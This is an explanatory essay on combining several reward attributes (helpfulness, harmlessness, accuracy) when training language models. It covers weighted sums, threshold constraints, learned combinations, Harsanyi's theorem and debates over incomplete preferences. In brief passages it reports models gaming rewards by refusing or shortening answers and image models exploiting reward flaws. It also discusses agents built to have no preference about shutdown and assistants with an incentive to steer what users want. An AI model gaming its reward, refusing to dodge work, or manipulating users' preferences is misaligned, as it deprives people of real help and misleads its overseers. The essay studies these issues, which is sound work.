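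One way to distinguish P from Q is to apply each reward to a different part of the answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether a database query is correct. The method estimates which tokens (words or pieces of words) matter to each check and applies that reward's advantage to them. If this worked for harmlessness, training could discourage the sentence about mixing products and encourage the rest of answer P, even though P's total advantage is zero. The method learned faster than the alternatives in tests on database queries, instructions with several constraints and calls to software tools.

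### What fixed weights trade away

Under equal weights, any change that adds 3 points of helpfulness and removes 2 points of harmlessness raises the sum. Training could therefore move from R to an answer scoring (8,3,5), and the same change would raise the sum again from there. A judge might accept that change for a very safe answer but refuse it for a risky one, much as the students in the vaccine study gave extra weight to a vaccine's worst attribute.

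Liu and colleagues observed a trade-off of this kind when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to a reward for correct answers and a reward for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the last two rows, the model earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

| Training | Correct | Too long |
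|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, the model quickly learned to write short answers and lost some accuracy. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length to three quarters or a half, the share of overlong AIME answers under GRPO changed by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of one quarter had a clear effect.

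An attribute's weight sets how much it counts toward the total reward, but not how easy it is to improve. A model can make an answer shorter much more easily than it can make it correct. Harmlessness may also be easier to improve than helpfulness, since a model can become harmless by refusing to answer.

Correlated attributes cause a different problem. If detailed answers tend to score well on both helpfulness and accuracy, the sum counts the detail twice. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, studied a correction that removes the correlation before adding the scores. But the correction can make an attribute's effective weight negative. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.8, this happens when one weight is less than half the other. In an experiment with two nearly identical rewards, training lowered the one with the smaller weight.

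### Treating one attribute as a constraint

The conditional length reward is a simple constraint. For the answers about mould, the equivalent is

r = s + h + a if s ≥ t, and r = s otherwise

With a threshold of t = 4, answer P gets a reward of 1, while Q and R still get 15. This rule is not additive, because extra helpfulness does not raise the reward until the answer is safe enough. It can therefore represent a judge who rejects dangerous answers however useful they are, which a sum with fixed weights cannot do if helpfulness has no upper limit.

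In the experiment, the condition raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, but also produced more overlong answers. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact gains are uncertain. The condition also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers.

One disadvantage of a threshold is that a tiny difference in the harmlessness score can decide whether helpfulness counts at all, so the scores need to be accurate near the threshold.

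Another approach is to require a minimum average harmlessness c, and to maximise

h + a + λ(s − c)

while raising λ whenever the average falls below c. This is a weighted sum at every moment, but the algorithm adjusts the weight. A constraint on the average also allows some dangerous answers if the others are very safe. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, describe such methods as often unstable and hard to optimise.

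### Learning how the attributes combine

A developer can learn how to combine attribute scores from overall ratings instead of choosing the weights. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten language models, which they call judges, to score answers. Each judge had a rubric and scored one attribute, such as truthfulness, harmlessness or clarity. Another language model played 14 people, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 answers, one of these simulated people, chosen at random, gave an overall rating.

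The learner had to predict this rating from the ten scores s_1, ..., s_10. One version was a generalised additive model, which learns a curve for each attribute and adds the results:

f(s) = f_1(s_1) + ... + f_10(s_10)

The other was a small neural network, which can also learn interactions between attributes:

f(s) = W_2 max(0, W_1 s + b_1) + b_2

The W's and b's are parameters that the network learns. The results on answers outside the training data were:

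| Method | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Best single attribute | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten scores | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of curves | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The sum of curves is still additive scalarisation, and letting the attributes interact improved the result by only 0.003. When the learner predicted the average rating of all 14 simulated people, the sum of curves did slightly better than the network (0.695 against 0.690). These ratings therefore show almost no sign of the interactions that Birnbaum found for vaccines, but a language model produced the ratings, and it may not combine attributes as people do.

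The advantage of the curves over linear regression is also hard to interpret, because Sprejer and colleagues describe their linear baselines as regressions on the average score or on the best single score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weighting the ten attributes differently, which a weighted sum could also do.

Harmlessness was among the attributes that contributed least to the predictions. One possible reason is that few of the answers were harmful, so the harmlessness scores hardly differed. The learned combination would still predict ratings of similar answers well. But if a developer used it as a reward, training might produce harmful answers with little loss of score, because harmlessness contributes so little to the score.

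### Training on each reward separately

Liang and colleagues compared adding the rewards, multiplying them, GDPO, and a method that trains on each reward separately. Their method, PRISM, learns one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that imitates answers with a low score on any reward. All of these policies share one language model. When the model writes, each policy gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and PRISM combines them:

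z = α_1 z_1 + ... + α_N z_N − γ z_negative

The table shows how answers from a model with three billion parameters scored on two sets of prompts:

| Method | Alpaca: useful | Alpaca: harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: useful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.03 | 3.49 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| Product | 3.02 | 3.48 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 | 3.44 | 4.79 | 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 | 4.86 | 6.36 |

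PRISM was better on both attributes, but the differences are small. The results varied more on science questions, where the overall score combined correctness with following a required format. For one small model, PRISM scored 62.7 and the sum 41.4, mainly because training on the sum often failed to teach the format. For the three-billion-parameter model, the scores were 69.3 and 68.7. Liang and colleagues also report that PRISM led the best alternative by 8 points for a third model, but one of the averages behind that figure leaves out a component, and including that component reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

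In theory, PRISM's combined policy is the best one for a weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty that grows when any single reward is low, so these results don't show that adding is the wrong description of what people value. The experiments suggest that training directly on a sum can be an inefficient way to maximise it, and that the penalty may help. In a test on calling software tools, accuracy fell from 36.2 to 34.4 per cent when the rewards shared one policy, and to 34.8 per cent without the negative policy. For the answers about mould, such a penalty would favour R over P and Q, but P and Q would still tie if the rewards had equal weights.

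Changing the α's can break that tie without new training. Liang and colleagues gave one reward a weight of 0.55 and two others 0.25 each. Correctness was highest, at 31.5 per cent, when it had the largest weight, and format was highest, at 98.1 per cent, when it had the largest weight. The effects were small, since the model had scored 31.1 per cent for correctness and 99.3 per cent for format on the same benchmark in the main experiment.

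The weights can also depend on the prompt:

r(x, y) = w_h(x) h + w_s(x) s + w_a(x) a

Harmlessness might count three times as much for a question about chemicals as for a request for a poem. With weights of 1, 3 and 1, answers P, Q and R get 17, 33 and 25. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate of this kind for an image-generating model, along with a veto to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards. It normalises three rewards separately because a plain sum was hard to optimise. For any one prompt, a prompt-dependent sum is still an ordinary weighted sum, so other pairs of answers will get the same total for opposite reasons.

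### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

A single reward fitted to several people's comparisons can contradict all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for Bradley-Terry and for many other convex losses. (This is a separate paper from Ge's work on linear utilities.)

Suppose that the learner describes each answer by its detail and its caution, both scored out of 300. Ann and Ben value an answer at its detail plus three times its caution. Cal wants as little detail as possible and doesn't care about caution. All three compare every pair of answers, and the learner fits one linear reward to the pooled results:

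| Answer | Detail | Caution | Ann and Ben's utility | Cal's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 900 | −300 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 800 | −200 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 400 | −100 | 0.542 |
| 4 | 98 | 101 | 401 | −98 | 0.538 |

Everyone prefers answer 4 to answer 3, but the fitted reward ranks answer 3 higher. In each of the other five pairs, the more detailed answer wins by two votes to one, so the learner gives detail a positive weight. Answers 3 and 4 are so similar that their rewards differ little under any moderate weights, and therefore the unanimous vote has little effect on the fit.

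Misranking these two answers would hardly matter by itself, but the reward is linear, so it also misranks any pair that differs in the same proportions. If one answer has 50 fewer points for detail than another and 25 more for caution, Ann, Ben and Cal all prefer it, but the reward ranks it lower.

The result depends on the limited form of the reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that if the learner can assign any score to each answer and people compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by how many votes they win. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer then always ranks higher. Ge and colleagues also assume that each person's ranking comes from a linear utility, so the failure occurs even though the reward has the right form for every individual. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect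 value in the proof but say that the theorem still holds after correcting it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 answers, so the number of answers grows with the degree. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

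They also show that better data can help. If the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, as long as at least two people have different utilities. In the example, scaling all the differences to the same length is enough to put answer 4 above answer 3. But the fitted reward then ranks answer 2 above answer 1, against the majority's preference.

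Such reversals seem uncommon in practice. In the data from groups of five, Nasipuri and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences, compared with 0.4 per cent for their method.

### Attributes in place of people

Hollender and Kraiczy apply the same theorem to principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by treating each principle as a voter. If a judge says which answer is more helpful, which is more harmless and which is more accurate, and the learner fits one reward to the pooled verdicts, that reward can favour an answer that is worse on all three. Three principles are also more likely to agree than hundreds of people are, so there are more unanimous preferences that the reward could contradict.

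The theorem does not apply in the same way to a judge who adds up the attribute utilities before choosing between two answers. If each attribute utility is linear in the features, so is their sum. The Bradley-Terry model then describes the judge correctly, and the learner finds the judge's weights if it has enough varied comparisons. The sum takes into account how much better an answer is on each attribute, while a vote records only which answer is better.

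A judge who considers helpfulness in one comparison and harmlessness in the next is more like a group of voters than a single voter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences can form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. It also cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal a hidden mixture of different judges, so the learner needs rankings of three or more answers. The same limit should apply to one person who switches between attributes at random.

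Fitting a separate reward for each attribute and then adding the rewards with positive weights avoids the failure. If every attribute's reward ranks one answer higher, the weighted sum does too. Negative weights, which the correction for correlated rewards can produce, remove this guarantee.

The two cases also differ morally, because a person loses a say in how the model behaves when a reward overrides Cal, but no one does when a judge decides that accuracy matters little in a bedtime story.

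### What tie labels add

Some datasets let the judge call two answers equally good. Flanigan and Si report that Liu and others (not the group behind GDPO) applied a version of Bradley-Terry with ties to language models in 2024, and found that ignoring the ties made learning worse. This makes sense for a single-utility model, because a tie is evidence that the two answers have similar rewards, whereas the model would treat a forced choice between them as evidence that one is better.

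A tie label would not record the conflict between P and Q. A judge who is torn between them may call them a tie, but judges also use that label for two answers that differ only in wording, so the learner cannot tell from the label which case it is.

The learner in Flanigan and Si's simulations worked without separate labels for indifference and conflict, but it was given the options' scores on each feature and only had to find the weights. A reward model that learns from overall comparisons isn't given those scores. A separate label for conflict, like the "incomparable" answer in Drago and colleagues' model, would at least show which pairs of answers involve a difficult trade-off.

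### The case for one score

Training has to change the model's parameters in some direction, and a single reward always provides one. If the developer accepted only changes that improved every attribute, training would often stall. With ten independent attributes, the number Sprejer and colleagues used, one answer is better than the other on all ten in only one of every 512 random pairs. PRISM trains on separate rewards, but it still needs weights to select the next word when generating text.

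A model that has to answer the question about mould must also settle the trade-off somehow. Explicit weights at least let people see how much harmlessness counts and argue that it should count more. Sums of attribute scores have this advantage over a reward model fitted to overall comparisons, which has no such weights to inspect. But the weights can be misleading, because an attribute's influence also depends on how easy it is to improve and how strongly it correlates with the others. A developer who changes a weight therefore needs to check what happens to each attribute after training.

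That check is possible only if the developer keeps the attribute scores. Storing three numbers for each answer instead of one takes little extra space, and training can still use their sum. The developer would then notice if the model started to write more answers like P and fewer like Q, even though the average reward stayed at 15.

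## Choosing an action from separate utilities

A machine that keeps the attribute scores apart still needs a way to act on them. Suppose it has to follow one of three policies, and each policy always leads to the same result:

| Policy | u_1 | u_2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

No policy beats another on both attributes, so all three are in the Pareto set. But a machine that maximises a weighted sum never picks C. With a weight of w on the first attribute and 1 − w on the second, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C always scores 4. For any w, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more.

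### Policies that no weighted sum selects

A fifty-fifty mixture of A and B averages (5,5), which beats C on both attributes, so C never has the highest weighted sum. If a mixture beats a policy on every attribute, the mixture has a higher weighted sum, so at least one policy in it does too. Conversely, by a theorem about separating convex sets, if no mixture beats a policy on every attribute, some non-negative weights give that policy the highest weighted sum, perhaps tied with others.

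The mixture is better than C if only the averages matter, which may be true for a delivery robot that makes thousands of trips. But someone who tosses a coin between two flats ends up with one that is completely dark or one that is unbearably noisy. If this person values a flat by its worse attribute, C is worth 4 and the coin toss is worth 0 however it lands, even though the worse of its two averages is 5. So a machine's non-additive rule must specify whether to score each outcome and then average the scores, or to score the averages, whereas the order makes no difference with a sum.

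Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem for reinforcement learning with several objectives, has the same structure. A submarine can fetch one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach:

| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

All ten trips are in the Pareto set. A weighted sum subtracts a fixed penalty per step from the treasure's value. The trip to the treasure worth 124 scores highest if the penalty is below 123/18, or about 6.8, and the trip to the treasure worth 1 scores highest if it is above that. None of the eight trips in between scores highest at any penalty.

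A submarine that goes for the largest treasure 72 per cent of the time, and the smallest otherwise, averages 14 steps per trip and brings back treasure worth about 90 on average. The direct 14-step trip brings back 50. But if the submarine carries air for only 14 steps, the mixed strategy makes it run out 72 per cent of the time. A designer could handle this with a reward equal to the treasure's value for trips of at most 14 steps and zero for longer ones. That reward is a single number but not a weighted sum of treasure and time.

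Which policies a weighted sum can select also depends on the scales of the scores. If we take the square root of every score, A becomes (3.2, 0) and C becomes (2, 2), so C wins with equal weights. The Pareto set stays the same. For any option in a finite Pareto set without ties, there is an increasing transformation of each attribute that makes the option win by simple addition. So the fact that no weighted sum of the original scores selects C matters only if those scores represent more than a ranking on each attribute.

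### The dispute over scalar reward

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence as serving to maximise reward. They meant a scalar reward, a single number at each step, and argued that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums miss policies like C. They add that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on one attribute outweighs every possible gain on another.

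Policies like C count against weighted sums, but not against scalar reward in general, because the reward for the submarine with limited air is also scalar. The claim about lexicographic orderings is correct when the attributes vary continuously. If safety could take any value between 0 and 1, each level of safety would need its own interval of utilities, and the number line cannot hold that many separate intervals. But with finitely many options, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking as the lexicographic ordering.

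A more serious limitation comes from adding up rewards over time. Suppose a household robot does two jobs, each either cleaning or cooking, and its owner wants one of each. If the reward is a for cleaning and b for cooking, then a + b must be greater than both 2a and 2b, which is impossible. The designer can solve this by making the reward for the second job depend on the first, but then the robot's description of its current state has to include its past. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the desire to keep a promise, and cites formal versions by David Abel and others (2021) and Michael Bowling and others (2023).

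Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a single utility, because one curved function can produce the same behavior. For example, if an animal's utility is √food + √water, extra food is worth more when the animal has eaten little.

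Their practical arguments are more convincing. If the owner's priorities change, an agent that knows how each policy performs on each attribute can switch policies at once, while an agent that has learned only the totals may have to start learning again. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent should learn a set of policies that covers every utility function its overseers might have. The agent then selects one policy to follow, and the overseers review the result.

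However, the selection step still needs a rule that turns several scores into one choice, so part of the disagreement is about when to combine the objectives. Silver and colleagues combine them before the agent learns, and Vamplew and colleagues do so afterwards.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to settle which rule to use. It relies on four axioms about preferences among lotteries. Two are completeness and transitivity, as in the first section but applied to lotteries. The other two are:

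- **Independence:** if a is better than b, then a chance p of a, and otherwise c, is better than a chance p of b, and otherwise c.
- **Continuity:** if a is better than b and b is better than c, then some lottery between a and c is better than b, and another is worse than b.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some utility function.

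Harsanyi's theorem was about a society and its members, but the mathematics is the same for a judge and their attributes. Suppose the judge's overall preferences obey the axioms, and so does the ranking of lotteries on each attribute. Suppose also that the overall preferences respect unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another on every attribute, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better on some attribute, it is strictly better overall. Then there are positive weights for which

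U = w_1 u_1 + ... + w_d u_d + c

The proof has three main steps:

1. If two lotteries are equally good on every attribute, unanimity makes them equally good overall. The overall utility therefore depends only on the attribute utilities, so U = F(u_1, ..., u_d).
2. A fifty-fifty mixture of two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, both overall and on each attribute. The same is true of other proportions. So F changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two attainable lists of utilities.
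3. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. If two lotteries differ only on attribute i, unanimity requires w_i to be positive.

The three policies show how demanding these premises are. Suppose a judge values A and B equally and prefers C to both. By independence, a coin toss between A and B is as good as A, so the judge prefers C to the coin toss. But the coin toss gives average utilities of (5,5), so unanimity requires the judge to prefer it to C. A judge with these preferences has to reject at least one premise.

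Unanimity has moral force when the parties are people, because a society that overrides what every member wants owes them an explanation. This reason doesn't apply to attributes, which have no wishes to override. Ha and Haddawy's two plans in the vaccine section showed that a judge who multiplies attribute utilities can prefer a lottery that is worse on every attribute.

Unanimity among lotteries already implies that only the probabilities for each attribute taken separately matter, which was the condition for an additive utility. So for a single person, Harsanyi's theorem comes close to assuming additivity rather than giving an independent argument for it.

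It is also unclear what it means for an attribute to obey the axioms. Quietness has no preferences between lotteries, so we have to ask the judge whether a guaranteed 5 for quietness is as good as an even chance of 10 or 0, while holding light fixed. The answer may depend on how light the flat is. Utilities fitted with the Bradley-Terry model don't solve this, since their scale comes from how often the judge makes mistakes, not from the judge's attitude to risk. The average of (5,5) may then mean nothing to the judge.

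The axioms for the overall preferences are controversial too. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends them, gives an example of someone who violates independence. This person prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning cut by a third. Continuity rules out people who would not accept even the smallest risk of serious harm for a faster journey. Completeness rules out anyone who, faced with two options, neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

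### The argument from trades

The main argument for completeness is that people without it can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose someone who uses the Pareto comparison owns flat y from the first section, which scores (3,3). They may swap y for x = (4,1), because neither flat beats the other. They may then swap x for z = (2,2) for the same reason. They end up with a flat that is both noisier and darker than the one they started with.

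Someone who was merely indifferent in both comparisons could not make this mistake, because y and z would then be equally good.

Gustafsson acknowledges that the argument is incomplete, because nothing requires the owner to accept either swap. He therefore constructs a series of offers that a cautious chooser has to accept to their own cost. Here is a version with flats, in which the chooser starts with y:

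| Offer | If the chooser accepts | If the chooser declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gets (2.9, 2.9) and stops | goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | gets (2.8, 2.8) and stops | goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | gets x = (4, 1) and stops | goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | gets (3.9, 0.9) | keeps y = (3, 3) |

The chooser knows all the offers in advance and works backwards. At offer 4, neither flat beats the other, so the chooser might take either. At offer 3, declining could therefore lead to (3.9, 0.9), which is worse than x, but not to anything better than x, so a cautious chooser accepts x. At offer 2, the choice is then between (2.8, 2.8) and x, and the chooser might again take either. At offer 1, declining could therefore lead to (2.8, 2.8) but not to anything better than (2.9, 2.9). The cautious chooser accepts (2.9, 2.9), although declining every offer would have kept y.

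This argument assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice. Gustafsson regards an option the chooser has already given up as a sunk cost.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects this assumption for artificial agents in *There are no coherence theorems*, a post from 2023. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down, so an agent that has swapped y for x refuses z. The policy also works on the table of offers, where an agent that has declined x will not accept (3.9, 0.9), and one that has declined (2.9, 2.9) will not accept (2.8, 2.8). Under this policy, declining the first offer can lead only to x or y, so the cautious argument for accepting it no longer applies.

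Thornley also argues that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as strict preference is transitive and the agent can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent gave up a and now has to choose between b and c. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only if b is worse than a, and c is worse than b. By transitivity, c is then also worse than a. Both options are therefore worse than a, and an agent that foresaw them would have kept a.

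The agent's memory does the work here, and this has a cost for anyone who tries to learn from its choices.

 

An agent that once owned y refuses to swap x for z, while an otherwise identical agent that never owned y might accept. A learner who sees only the refusal would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers x to z.

Thornley's title refers to the common claim in AI safety that theorems show any agent can be exploited unless it maximises expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes which preferences fit a utility function, so it doesn't show that agents with other preferences can be exploited. Arguments based on trades are about exploitation, but they need extra assumptions like Gustafsson's.

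### Committees that veto and committees that bargain

Much of this debate took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth suggests thinking of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that accepts a trade only if no member loses. If one member cares about quiet and another about light, this rule is the Pareto comparison. Wentworth notes that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences over finitely many options.

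The committee keeps y when someone offers x, because the member who cares about light vetoes the swap. The committee therefore never ends up with z. But vetoes can also block improvements. If the committee starts with z and could swap it for x and then x for y, it refuses the first swap and never gets y.

Wentworth changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. They argue that the members would do better to sign a contract. Suppose the committee starts with x, y or z at random and receives one offer, which is equally likely to be either of the other flats. With vetoes, it accepts only a swap from z to y. Under the contract, one member stops blocking swaps from z to x, and the other stops blocking swaps from x to y:

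| | Ends with x | Ends with y | Ends with z | Average quiet | Average light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Contract | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.33 |

Both members gain, and the committee now ranks the flats y, x, z, as the sum does. If offers to swap x for y were twice as common as offers to swap z for x, the members could keep the chance of ending up with x the same by accepting the more common swap only half the time. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them.

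They point out a tension in their own argument: the members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Members who could foresee a swap from x to y would accept x for that reason and would not need a contract. The argument is stronger when someone else, such as a designer, sets the preferences of an agent that will not plan ahead. Even then, the designer needs to know which offers are likely. If offers that would make y the wrong choice are as likely as offers that would make x the wrong choice, committing to x or y in advance does not reduce the chance of a mistake.

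In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen gives a more formal version of Thornley's reply. The agent compares whole plans. Among the plans acceptable now, it picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

The agent's preferences might still gradually become complete, as each choice rules out others. Petersen proves that for agents that don't know what decisions lie ahead, no gaps in their preferences close unless new options appear, and that even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the process can go.

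For agents that do know, Petersen compares the situation to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. One objection, raised in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start, when it picks its plan.

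Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so which one matters depends on why someone wants incomplete preferences. Thornley wants to build agents that have no preference about when people shut them down, so for him it matters a great deal whether both plans were available at the start.

### Utility theory without completeness

In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that incomplete preferences can still have a utility function if they satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms. Whenever the person prefers a to b, the function gives a the higher expected utility. But a can also have the higher expected utility when the person doesn't prefer it, because the function ranks even options that the person cannot compare. For a Pareto judge, every sum of the separate utilities with positive weights is a function of this kind.

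In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, under their axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that a is at least as good as b exactly when a's expected utility is at least as high as b's under every function in the set. Drago and colleagues build on this work in their model with four answers. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) obtains a similar set for people who also lack precise probabilities.

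One option is at least as good as another on both attributes exactly when its weighted sum is at least as high for every choice of non-negative weights, so a Pareto judge allows every rate of exchange between the attributes. A judge with a narrower range of weights can compare more options. If w is between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, x scores between 2.2 and 2.8, so this judge ranks the flats y, x, z without having a single utility. The same judge still cannot rank policies A and B.

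Two rules can use the same set of possible weights but keep different options. The first keeps an option unless a single other option beats it under every choice of weights. The second, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, is stricter and keeps only options that are best under at least one choice of weights. If any weights are allowed, policy C passes Wentworth's committee and the first rule but fails Levi's.

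Levi's rule can seem too strict when the judge has definite weights that the machine doesn't know. C is certainly not the best policy, but it guarantees a score of 4, while A or B could score 0.

Incomplete preferences also create a problem with gambles. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that can conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides which flat the judge gets:

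| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| G | y = (3, 3) | x = (4, 1) |
| H | (3.9, 0.9) | (2.9, 2.9) |

Stochastic Dominance requires the judge to prefer G, because each flat in H is a slightly worse version of a flat that G offers with the same probability. But whichever way the coin lands, the flat from H is incomparable to the flat from G, so Statewise Maximality permits the judge not to prefer G. The representation with a set of utilities favours G, because G has the higher average on both utilities, (3.5, 2) against (3.4, 1.9). The two principles never conflict in this way for a judge with complete preferences.

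Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. Preferences only need to avoid cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Petersen's rule builds on one that Bradley proposed.

### Soft maximin

Designers who need a decision can choose a rule that ranks every option but protects the worst attribute. The maximin rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest. It selects C, but it would also select (0.1, 0.1) over (10, 0). Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, test gentler versions, which apply a concave function f to each score before adding:

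g = f(u_1) + ... + f(u_d)

A concave function rises more slowly as the score increases, so improving a low score counts for more than improving a high one. Three of their functions are:

- **ELA:** f(u) = 1 − exp(−u)
- **LELA:** f(u) = 1 + u − exp(−u)
- **SFELLA:** f(u) = ln(u + 1) for positive scores, and 1 − exp(−u) otherwise

The last column of the table shows how large t has to be before a balanced policy scoring (t, t) beats policy A:

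| Rule | Policy A (10, 0) | Policy C (4, 4) | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| LELA | 11.0 | 9.96 | 4.5 |
| SFELLA | 2.40 | 3.22 | 2.3 |
| ELA | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.7 |
| Maximin | 0 | 4 | 0 |

LELA is almost linear for positive scores, so it still selects A. SFELLA selects C. It allows some trading between attributes, but much less when a score is negative. Offsetting a score of −3 on one attribute would take a score of about 190 million on another.

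Smith and colleagues tested these functions in simple grid worlds. They compared SFELLA with a method that first brings safety up to a threshold and then maximises performance. Earlier work had found that agents using thresholds sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high. SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training.

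In a foraging task, Smith and colleagues also compared SFELLA with an earlier exponential rule, which ranks options as ELA does. The two performed similarly. When the researchers added a resource that did not run out, the SFELLA agent collected more of it with little loss of the other resource.

These rules are still additive scalarisation, since they add transformed utilities into one number. Like the power means in the vaccine section, they cannot represent a judge whose ranking on two attributes depends on the level of a third. They also need a meaningful zero, so a designer has to decide what level of each attribute counts as acceptable. Subtracting 5 from every score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the policies, but it turns C into (−1, −1) and A into (5, −5), and SFELLA then scores A as a catastrophe. The grid worlds test whether agents learn well with these functions, but they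 don't test whether the functions match anyone's values.

### A single utility as the standard of rationality

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating any single utility as the standard that people or machines should meet. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require one. They cite Thornley and Petersen against the argument from trades. They also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

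They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, then weighs the values against each other where they can, and finally decides, even if some options remain unranked. A weighted sum can still describe some choices well, such as when someone comparing two train tickets can readily put a price on an hour. But the same person may have no rate of exchange between freedom and security.

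They also argue that maximising expected utility is often computationally intractable, and that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the theory predicts little. Keeping utilities separate does not clearly make computation easier, since a Pareto set can be enormous. It also predicts little unless we restrict what the attributes can be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' strongest reason for keeping an assistant's preferences incomplete is that complete preferences can give it an incentive to influence what people want. A careers adviser's software that assigns one number to every life may steer people towards the lives it scores highest before they have worked out what they want. An assistant that adds up rewards across all its conversations has a similar incentive to persuade users to ask for things that are easy to provide. They propose giving an assistant complete preferences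 within each task but none between different sequences of tasks. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

A machine with incomplete preferences also needs a way to handle choices that those preferences don't settle. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the system can ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report the decision, so that people can check afterwards whether they would have made the same choice.
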